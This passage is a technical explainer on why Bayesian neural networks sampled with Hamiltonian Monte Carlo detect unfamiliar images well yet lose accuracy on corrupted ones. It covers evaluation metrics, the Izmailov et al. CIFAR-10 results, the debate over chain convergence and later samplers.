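# Bayesian neural networks under distribution shift: why they can detect unfamiliar inputs yet predict poorly on them

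## Detecting an unfamiliar input and predicting correctly on it

A neural network that classifies images is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an image's pixels into a probability for each class. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training images well, and the network uses that setting for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution.

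Researchers hoped that this averaging would flag inputs unlike the training data and keep predictions accurate when the inputs changed. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed such averages more exactly than anyone had before. They found that the averages detected unfamiliar images well but gave surprisingly poor predictions on altered ones.

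### From one weight setting to many

The starting point is the prior, $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ that one assumes before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

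$$p(w\mid \mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. A weight setting ends up with high posterior density if it explains the labels well and was not too implausible to begin with. For a new input $x$, the prediction is then the Bayesian model average (BMA):

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

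Suppose only three weight settings were possible, all equally probable after training, and they gave the label "7" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The Bayesian model average (BMA) would give it 0.6. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, note that the BMA formula is uncontroversial because it follows from the elementary rules of probability. But for a real network, the formula is an integral over millions of dimensions with no closed form, so practitioners draw a finite number of weight settings from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and average their predictions.

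Ordinary training is the crudest version of this. It looks for the MAP solution (maximum a posteriori), the single setting with the highest posterior density:

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)\bigr]$$

With a Gaussian prior, the second term is a penalty on large weights, which engineers call weight decay. It pushes any weight that doesn't improve the fit towards zero. Wilson and Izmailov describe the MAP solution as a posterior concentrated at a single point. This loses little if the data determine the weights closely. But the data usually leave a modern network's weights far from determined, so many quite different settings fit about equally well.

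A deep ensemble partly covers them. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of a network (five by default) on the same data from different random starts and averaged the predicted probabilities. They presented this as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov disagree. They argue that separate runs settle in separate regions of good weights, so a handful of runs may approximate the Bayesian model average (BMA) better than many samples from a single region. On a one-dimensional problem where they could compute the BMA almost exactly, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a standard single-region approximation, which was far too confident in the gaps between data points. However, that is a toy problem, and *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) argues that ensembles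 are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is designed to sample from the posterior itself. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2011) pictures a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position represents the weights, and the height is minus the log of the posterior density, so plausible weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the puck a random push, follows its path in many small steps and stops after a set time. An exact simulation would keep the total energy constant, and the algorithm would always accept the new position. Because the small steps introduce errors, the algorithm accepts with a probability that falls as the spurious gain in energy grows, and otherwise returns the puck to where it began. It then repeats the process with another random push, and in the long run the positions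 follow the true posterior. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues offer HMC as a tool for studying BNNs, not as a practical way to build them.

### What can change about an input

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The important distinction here is whether the new inputs still have a correct answer.

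Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relation between an input and its label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, blurring a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, changes its pixels, but the correct label is still "frog".

Domain shift is a covariate shift in which the same kinds of object come from a different source. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common example of a network that learns handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and then has to read photographs of house numbers, where each digit keeps the same label.

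Under semantic shift, an input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, so any class it predicts is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives an image of an airplane.

Papers differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the definition can reverse a result. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an input as OOD only under semantic shift, and treats the blurred frog as familiar because a classifier should cope with it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) includes new classes, corruptions and other domains in OOD detection. Flagging the blurred frog is therefore an error under the first definition and a success under the second.

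### Two tasks and two scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one. A detector gives each input a score, such as one minus the model's highest class probability, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. To test a detector, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the fraction of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the fraction of familiar inputs flagged, across all thresholds. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

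Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting correctly on shifted inputs. Its basic measure is accuracy, the share of inputs the model labels correctly. Accuracy is useful only when the inputs still have a correct label among the model's classes. Every cat-and-dog classifier has zero accuracy on photos of airplanes, so accuracy on those photos can't be used to compare classifiers.

The class labels play no part at all in the AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues make the point sharply by writing down the ideal detector, which thresholds the ratio

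$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

that is, how common the input is in the unfamiliar distribution relative to the familiar one. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms. One could compute this ratio, if one knew the two densities, without any idea of what a frog is.

Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make its predictions worse. Li and colleagues took a network for CIFAR-10 and trained a second version to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on an extra set of outlier images. Detection improved on most semantic-shift benchmarks, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images dropped by more than 10%. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports that as the weight on a detection term in training rose from zero to 0.005, the detector's false-positive rate fell from 35% to 6%, while the error rate on shifted inputs rose from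 under 10% to over 15%. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that a network predicts well. The trade-off is not inevitable, however, since the training method proposed in that paper kept detection strong with about 88% accuracy on shifted inputs, compared with 73% for one rival method.

### Measures that take confidence into account

Unlike accuracy, the log-likelihood penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain one. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so higher is better. A correct label with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues favour it because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

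Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers: of all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out as follows. Sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

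$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A useless model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE). On a balanced set of ten classes, a model that always answers "frog" with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero, because it is right 10% of the time.

Selective prediction puts confidence to work. The model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other inputs to a person or a fallback. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the scheme to Pap smear images, keeping the most confident share of the predictions and deferring the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and the area under it is the AURC, where lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues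 (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the version for a finite test set of $N$ inputs:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)}$$

Here $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident predictions, so it depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Luo and colleagues stress that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking. For example, halving every confidence ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

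*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the AURC adds up the wrong quantity, selective risk, over thresholds. A simpler problem is that the AURC shrinks both when a model makes fewer mistakes and when it ranks its mistakes better. Paplhám and colleagues therefore rescale it so that 0 is the best possible ordering of a given model's answers and 1 is a random ordering.

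### Ten inputs and two models

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. Two models trained on handwritten digits are each given five new handwritten digits and five house numbers, each of which has a correct label.

| Input | Model A: confidence | Model A: answer | Model B: confidence | Model B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.99 | right |
| Handwritten 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.96 | right |
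| Handwritten 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.93 | right |
| Handwritten 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.88 | right |
| Handwritten 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.80 | right |
| House number 1 | 0.60 | right | 0.97 | right |
| House number 2 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.94 | right |
| House number 3 | 0.50 | wrong | 0.90 | wrong |
| House number 4 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.85 | right |
| House number 5 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.70 | right |

Low confidence is used here to flag an input as unfamiliar. Of the 25 possible pairs of a house number and a handwritten digit, Model A is less confident on the house number in all 25, so its AUROC is 1. Model B is less confident on the house number in 15, so its AUROC is 0.60, not much better than guessing. Although Model A is better at detecting the house numbers, it classifies only one of the five correctly, while Model B classifies four correctly.

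Model A is also worse calibrated than Model B on house numbers, despite its lower confidence. Its mean confidence is 0.50 and its accuracy is 0.20, a gap of 0.30. Model B's mean confidence is 0.87 and its accuracy is 0.80, a gap of 0.07.

Suppose an operator refers every input with a confidence below 0.8 to a person. Model A answers the five handwritten digits without error and refers every house number. Model B answers nine inputs, gets one of them wrong and refers one. Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error is and how much time the person has. Over all thresholds, Model B has the lower AURC, 0.065 against 0.113, because it makes so few mistakes. Model A does better on the rescaled area, scoring a perfect 0 because all its wrong answers are at the bottom of its ranking, while Model B scores 0.61. The AURC is also sensitive to where a mistake falls in the ranking. If Model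 B's single error were on house number 1, where its confidence is 0.97, instead of house number 3, its AURC would rise to 0.193. That is worse than Model A's, although Model A makes four times as many errors. Model B's accuracy and AUROC would not change.

The two abilities also diverge in real methods, though less neatly. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 ways of estimating uncertainty by how well each picked out the CIFAR-10 images on which its model erred more than the best possible predictor would, using about fifty human labels per image. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by OOD detection was only 0.18 for unfamiliar images of a similar kind and 0.04 for very different ones. A method's skill at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to its skill at detecting mistakes, although these were mistakes on familiar images, so the result does not bear directly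 on accuracy under shift.

### Why one method seemed to promise both

The hope that BNNs can detect unfamiliar inputs rests on the idea that plausible weight settings will disagree about them. All the weight settings with high posterior density fit the training data, so they should give similar predictions on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, the training data doesn't force them to agree. Wilson and Izmailov write that the further one moves from the data, the greater the variety of solutions consistent with it. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) still assumes that a reliable Bayesian model should behave this way. It tests a new method on points arranged in a ring and expects uncertainty in the empty middle.

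Disagreement of this sort is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge of the right model. It differs from aleatoric uncertainty, the noise or ambiguity in the data that no further training examples would remove. With entropy, $\mathcal{H}$, as the measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the two add up:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,w))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y;w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

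The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights. If two weight settings each give "1" and "7" a probability of one half, their average does too, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one setting predicts "1" with certainty and the other predicts "7" with certainty, the average is the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

If the weight settings disagree on an unfamiliar input, their average prediction spreads across more labels, confidence falls, and a detector can flag the input. The settings may not reliably disagree on such inputs, even with exact inference. Their disagreement also doesn't make the most probable label correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with pictures of letters, expecting the predictions to be incorrect and aiming for them to have low confidence. Larger ensembles were less confident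 on the letters. The member networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The case for accuracy needs a separate argument. Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging many high-performing models partly cancels their mistakes if some of those mistakes differ. Their method of sampling weights around each of several separately trained networks also gave better log-likelihoods than deep ensembles on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images. But the mistakes cancel only if the models perform well on the inputs in question, which training data guarantee, at most, for familiar inputs. A weight setting that classifies handwriting perfectly may do no better than chance on house numbers. Averaging many such settings spreads probability evenly across the labels, which helps detect the unfamiliar input but leaves the predicted label more or less random. In 2016, when nobody could compute an exact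 BMA for a modern image network, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already warned that even an exact one carries no guarantee of robustness to domain shift.

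## The CIFAR-10 experiment with near-exact Bayesian inference

In 2019, the best available evidence suggested that averaging over many weight settings helps a network cope with distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version on corrupted copies of the test images. They used 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, and none changed an image's correct label.

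Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption grew, but a deep ensemble of ten networks was the most robust. Two approximate Bayesian methods, dropout and variational inference, also did well. Dropout switches off random units during prediction and averages many passes. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, typically a separate Gaussian for each weight. The median calibration error across the corruptions was 0.127 for an ordinary network, 0.064 for variational inference, 0.037 for the ensemble and 0.034 for dropout.

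A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from size alone. Bayesian methods that treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain were no better calibrated than the ordinary network.

All of these methods were either rough approximations to the Bayesian model average (BMA) or not Bayesian at all. Nobody knew how the exact average would perform on corrupted images, but it was natural to expect a closer approximation to do even better.

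### Sampling the posterior of an image network

Izmailov and colleagues tested that expectation in April 2021 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and prioritized accurate sampling over reducing computation.

Izmailov and colleagues used ResNet-20-FRN, a standard 20-layer image classifier with two modifications. Most such networks use batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch. Because this dependence makes the likelihood's meaning unclear, they replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation (FRN), which treats each image separately. They also replaced the usual activation function, which has a kink, with a smooth one so that HMC would accept more of its proposed moves.

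They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which gave each of 512 TPU devices (Google's chips for machine learning) 80 images. They did not augment the training images, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping them. These random changes would make the posterior density fluctuate from one evaluation to the next, and the average over them is not a proper likelihood. Ovadia and colleagues did augment their images, so the scores in the two studies are not directly comparable.

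Each HMC sample needed a long simulated path through the space of weights. Izmailov and colleagues set the duration of the path to

$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior. The reasoning starts from a simple case. If the posterior were identical to the prior, every weight would swing back and forth with a period of $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on the random push at the start and not on where it began, so each sample would be independent of the one before. A real posterior is more complicated, but its spread turned out to be close to the prior's for most weights. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, the formula gives 70,248 steps per sample, and every step needs a pass through the whole training set.

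They ran three chains from different random starts. They discarded the first 50 samples from each chain, while it was still settling, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each sample took about an hour. The whole run needed over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training, so the same computing power could have trained the network the ordinary way more than 120,000 times.

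For comparison, Izmailov and colleagues trained a single network on the same images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method, and a deep ensemble of 50 such networks. They also ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that needs much less computation than HMC. SGLD estimates the downhill direction from a small batch of images and adds random noise to every step, so the weights keep moving across the posterior instead of settling at one point. Its samples are biased because the choice of batch adds extra noise and because SGLD skips HMC's accept-or-reject step.

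### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

The test under distribution shift used CIFAR-10-C, a public set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the same 16 corruptions as the 2019 comparison. The table gives the percentage of images each method labelled correctly. The second column shows the average over all corruptions and intensities.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
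| HMC | 89.64 | 70.91 | 18.73 |
| Single SGD network | 83.44 | 71.04 | 12.40 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 76.99 | 11.50 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 78.80 | 10.52 |

The HMC figures are averages of the three chains' separate results. On clean images, HMC was the most accurate of the four methods, about six points ahead of the single network and one point ahead of the ensemble. On corrupted images, it was almost eight points behind SGLD and six behind the ensemble.

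HMC and the single network were about equally accurate on corrupted images. They differed by 0.13 points, while the results of separate SGD runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.80. But HMC was much more accurate on clean images, so corruption reduced its accuracy more. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 10.4% to 29.1%, while the single network's rose from 16.6% to 29.0%. At high corruption intensities, the single network was more accurate than the average of all the HMC samples.

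The 2019 expectation therefore held for the methods it was based on, but failed for the method that was supposed to be closest to exact Bayesian inference. Ensembles again beat single networks on corrupted images, as did SGLD and variational inference (75.40%). Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the gains approximate Bayesian methods had shown on corrupted data might be a sign that they approximated the posterior badly.

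Izmailov and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits and added random noise to the test images. All the methods did about equally well without noise, but HMC's accuracy fell much faster as the noise grew. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, an SGD network labelled nearly 60% of the digits correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC sample.

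HMC draws typical weight settings from the posterior, whereas SGD looks for one of the best, so a single HMC sample usually fits the training data less well than an SGD network. Averaging the predictions of hundreds of HMC samples more than made up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. HMC did catch up with SGD on noisy images when it sampled from a sharply concentrated version of the posterior.

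None of the networks were trained on augmented images, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap would remain in normal practice. Izmailov and colleagues left combining HMC with data augmentation to future work.

### How good the detection was

To test detection, Izmailov and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and flagged the images on which the model had low confidence. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of a hundred other classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Both are cases of semantic shift for a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

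They compared HMC with the deep ensemble and with two methods designed for detection. ODIN rescales a network's outputs and slightly alters each image to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those typical of each class. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

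| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

Izmailov and colleagues describe this as good detection, and it is far better than guessing. But HMC's lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 is only 0.004, and the specialised methods are far ahead on house numbers. Out of 100 random pairs of a house number and a familiar photograph, HMC would wrongly rank the house number as more familiar in about 12, and the Mahalanobis method in about one. The comparison also omits detection using a single SGD network's confidence, so it doesn't show how much averaging contributed to detection.

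*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) later compared the same HMC samples with a deep ensemble on six pairs of datasets. HMC was clearly better at flagging images of house numbers as unfamiliar. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on these images was 0.892, compared with 0.837 for the ensemble. For models trained on CIFAR-100, HMC reached 0.858, while the ensemble scored 0.545, hardly better than guessing.

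HMC and the ensemble scored nearly the same on photographs of other objects. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, HMC scored 0.853 and the ensemble 0.844 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, HMC scored 0.849 and the ensemble 0.859. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the ensemble was ahead by 0.003 or less on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. HMC therefore had a large advantage only on images that look nothing like the training photographs.

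None of these tests shows whether HMC would have flagged the corrupted images that it misclassified. Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC's log-likelihood on the corrupted images was poor for most types of corruption, so its uncertainty didn't make up for its lost accuracy. Its calibration error was sometimes lower than that of the other methods and sometimes higher.

### Whether resemblance to HMC predicts fragility

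If accurate Bayesian inference makes a model fragile, methods whose predictions resemble HMC's should also be fragile. Izmailov and colleagues measured resemblance by agreement, the share of test images on which a method and HMC chose the same label. They also used total variation, which compares their full sets of class probabilities.

They suspected a connection because of three variants of SGLD. The first adds momentum, so each step partly continues the last. The second also varies the step size in cycles, which helps the sampler move between regions of good weights. The third also scales the steps separately for each weight. The two cyclical variants seemed to match HMC's predictions better than plain SGLD did, but both were less accurate on corrupted images. The next table ranks all the methods by their agreement with HMC on clean images.

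| Method | Agreement with HMC, % | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, % | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 85.48 | 71.04 | 12.40 |
| Variational inference | 88.75 | 75.40 | 11.05 |
| SGLD, cyclical and scaled | 90.96 | 73.42 | 14.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.52 | 76.99 | 11.50 |
| SGLD | 91.54 | 78.80 | 10.52 |
| SGLD with momentum | 91.98 | 78.20 | 11.18 |
| SGLD, cyclical | 92.67 | 76.43 | 13.20 |
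| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.01 | 70.91 | 18.73 |

As methods agree more with HMC, their accuracy on corrupted images mostly rises up to SGLD and then falls, with HMC itself the least accurate. Among the seven methods that need less compute than HMC, the correlation between agreement and the size of the accuracy drop is almost exactly zero, and the same is true for total variation. The cyclical and scaled variant has the largest drop of the seven, yet it agrees with HMC less often than the ensemble does.

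Agreement with HMC on the corrupted images supports the suspicion more strongly. Without the single SGD network, this agreement has a correlation of about 0.64 with the drop. However, six methods are very few, and part of the correlation is automatic. HMC mislabels 29% of the corrupted images, so a method that always agreed with it would make all the same mistakes.

A sampler developed since the 2021 study provides a sharper test. Kim and colleagues wanted a sampler that would explore the posterior widely with little compute, so they used small neural networks to learn the rule by which it moves. They trained these networks on image collections such as handwritten characters and medical pictures, with the goal of making the average of the sampled models predict held-out images well. They called the sampler L2E, for "learning to explore", and applied it to CIFAR-10 with the same network design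 and number of images as the HMC study.

L2E agreed with HMC on 94.6% of the clean test images, about as often as one HMC chain agrees with the others. A deep ensemble agreed with HMC on 92.0%. L2E also detected unfamiliar inputs better than the ensemble on all six pairs of datasets, with an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on corrupted images did not follow this pattern, as this table of averages over 15 corruption types shows.

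| Corruption intensity | Deep ensemble | Cyclical sampler | L2E | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 74.4% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 57.3% |

L2E almost matched the ensemble under the mildest corruption, but at the highest intensity its accuracy was 7.5 points lower than the ensemble's, and HMC's was 14.1 points lower. Like HMC, L2E detects unfamiliar images better than an ensemble but loses more accuracy when familiar images are corrupted. Kim and colleagues consider this weakness understandable because L2E is similar to HMC.

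But the similarity explains only part of the result. L2E stayed well above HMC at every intensity, by 6.6 points at the highest, even though the two gave the same label to nearly all the clean images. Like individual weight settings, two averages can agree closely on familiar data and still disagree on shifted data, so agreement on clean images is weak evidence about how a method will behave under shift.

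### Whether the chains sampled the true posterior

HMC is guaranteed to sample the true posterior only in the long run, and no test can prove that a run was long enough to find every large region of plausible weights. If the three chains missed such a region, the poor results on corrupted images might be due to the sampler rather than to Bayesian inference.

The standard check, called $\hat R$ (R-hat), compares chains that started in different places. One picks a quantity, such as a single weight, and records it in every sample. With $M$ chains of $N$ samples each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B/N$ the variance of the chains' means. Then

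$$\hat R=\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma_+^2}{W}-\frac{N-1}{MN},\qquad \hat\sigma_+^2=\frac{N-1}{N}\,W+\frac{B}{N}$$

If all the chains explore the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. If each chain stays in its own region, $\hat R$ is larger. For example, if a weight averages 0 in the first chain, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, with a variance of 0.1 within each, then $\hat R$ is about 14 with 240 samples per chain.

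Izmailov and colleagues computed $\hat R$ both for the class probabilities that the network gave to test images (function space) and for the weights themselves (weight space). In function space, about 91% of the values for CIFAR-10 were below 1.1, as were 98% for a second network that classified film reviews. In weight space, most values were small, but some were very large. In an early draft of the study, the scale of the chart for CIFAR-10 runs to 60 for the weights and to 4 for the predictions. They wrote in that draft that HMC mixed well in function space "but not in parameter space".

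About four years later, Lucius Bushnaq objected to the study in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He found it hard to believe that correct Bayesian updating could generalise worse than SGD, since Bayes' rule is the best way to use new information. He argued that the sampler was at fault, and that the poor weight-space values of $\hat R$ showed this.

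Bushnaq's argument starts from the fact that many weight settings can produce the same function. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical account of this redundancy, simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones. A correct sampler should therefore spend most of its time in the large regions that hold simple functions, which tend to generalise well. Bushnaq suggests that the chains instead jumped quickly between regions and gave too much weight to the small ones. Their predictions could then be similar enough to pass the test in function space even though the chains were sampling the wrong distribution.

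He is right that good mixing in function space doesn't prove that a chain has visited every region in proportion to its probability. Three chains could all miss the same region. However, he leaves out the results on ordinary test images, where HMC beat the single SGD network by 6.2 points and an ensemble of 50 networks by 1.2. It also beat both on the film reviews. If the chains had favoured weight settings that generalise poorly, we would expect HMC to do poorly on these data too, but it did worse than SGD only after the inputs changed.

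The proposed mechanism also fits badly with the evidence cited for it. Chains that jumped freely between regions would tend to visit the same ones, so their weight-space values would be close to 1. Large values suggest that the chains stayed apart. Izmailov and colleagues likewise think it extremely unlikely that a single chain jumps between isolated regions, and they describe each chain as exploring a large connected area. A stronger objection would be that each of the three chains stayed in its own area, and that these areas might not represent the rest of the posterior.

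Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average if the prior correctly describes how the labels are generated. A Gaussian prior over an image classifier's weights is chosen mainly for convenience and isn't meant to describe how photographs get their labels. Even an exact Bayesian model average (BMA) under such a prior can therefore predict worse than a network trained with SGD.

Matthew Hoffman, one of the study's four authors, gave his view in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum for the statistics package Stan. Other participants had pointed out that 1.1 is a loose threshold. A newer recommendation is 1.01, and the documentation for Stan's R interface suggests 1.05. One participant took the spread of values in the study as a sign that the chains had not converged, even allowing for some high values by chance.

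They also discussed a harmless reason for poor mixing in weight space. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Every good weight setting therefore has an enormous number of copies elsewhere in weight space, and missing them does not make a chain's predictions worse.

Hoffman conceded that the copies did not fully explain the disagreement between chains. If they did, $\hat R$ would be poor for the weights and perfect for the predictions, but the chains also disagreed on some predictions. He was "still not sure that anyone (including us)" had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of such a network. He concluded that HMC was much less hopeless for neural networks than he would have thought a few years earlier.

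The published study also cautions that nobody can be sure of convergence in general, and its poster calls the runs "our best approximation" of a true BNN. The exact posterior might lose more or less than 18.73 points on corrupted images. Bad sampling is much less likely to explain the whole effect, because L2E showed a milder form of the effect with a very different sampler, and *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* proves the simplest case of the failure without a sampler.

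### Later samplers

Newer methods try to cover more of the posterior by running many short chains in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, note that limited computing power restricted the 2021 study to a few sequential chains. They argue that a long chain explores such a complicated distribution inefficiently, because each sample resembles the one before. Izmailov and colleagues found only a slight benefit from dividing the same amount of computing among two or three chains, but this is weak evidence about how well dozens of chains would work.

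*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. It trains a deep ensemble and then starts a chain from each member, so no chain has to search for good weights or gets stuck among bad ones. It also drops the accept-or-reject test, which forces a sampler to take smaller steps as the number of weights grows. Dropping the test introduces a small error, which the method controls through its step size. The method ran up to ten times as fast as approaches based on a popular variant of HMC, and its predictions were as good or better.

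Starting a sampler's chains from trained networks could affect its accuracy under shift. SGD networks kept more of their accuracy than HMC did on corrupted images, and a short chain that starts at one may stay close to it. If such a sampler did well on CIFAR-10-C, the reason could be better coverage of the posterior or just its starting points. Telling these apart would require comparing its samples with the networks it started from.

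The published comparisons mostly don't measure accuracy on corrupted images. Sommer and Rügamer collected results for recent samplers on networks with 11 million to 218 million sampled weights, and the samplers generally matched or beat ensembles and other ordinary methods. On CIFAR-10, for example, one sampler reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble. But the collection has no accuracy figures for corrupted images, so we can't tell from it whether better sampling removes the weakness found in HMC in 2021.

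It does contain one detection result, from a version of the language model Llama 3 in which researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights. Compared with ordinary training, sampling raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, but the model's prediction loss on English text also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40 (lower is better).

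## Unused pixels in handwritten digits: how averaging does the damage

In June 2021, two months after the HMC study of CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues explained in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* how exact averaging can make predictions worse under distribution shift. Their explanation starts with pixels that have the same value in every image. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with the digit near the centre. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of these pixels are zero (black) in all 70,000 images.

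The training images don't show how a network should respond if one of these pixels lights up. An ordinary network ends up ignoring the pixel, while a Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages over many random responses to it.

### A weight that never affects the fit

In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies every pixel $x^i$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is the activation function ReLU:

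$$h_j=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Bigr)$$

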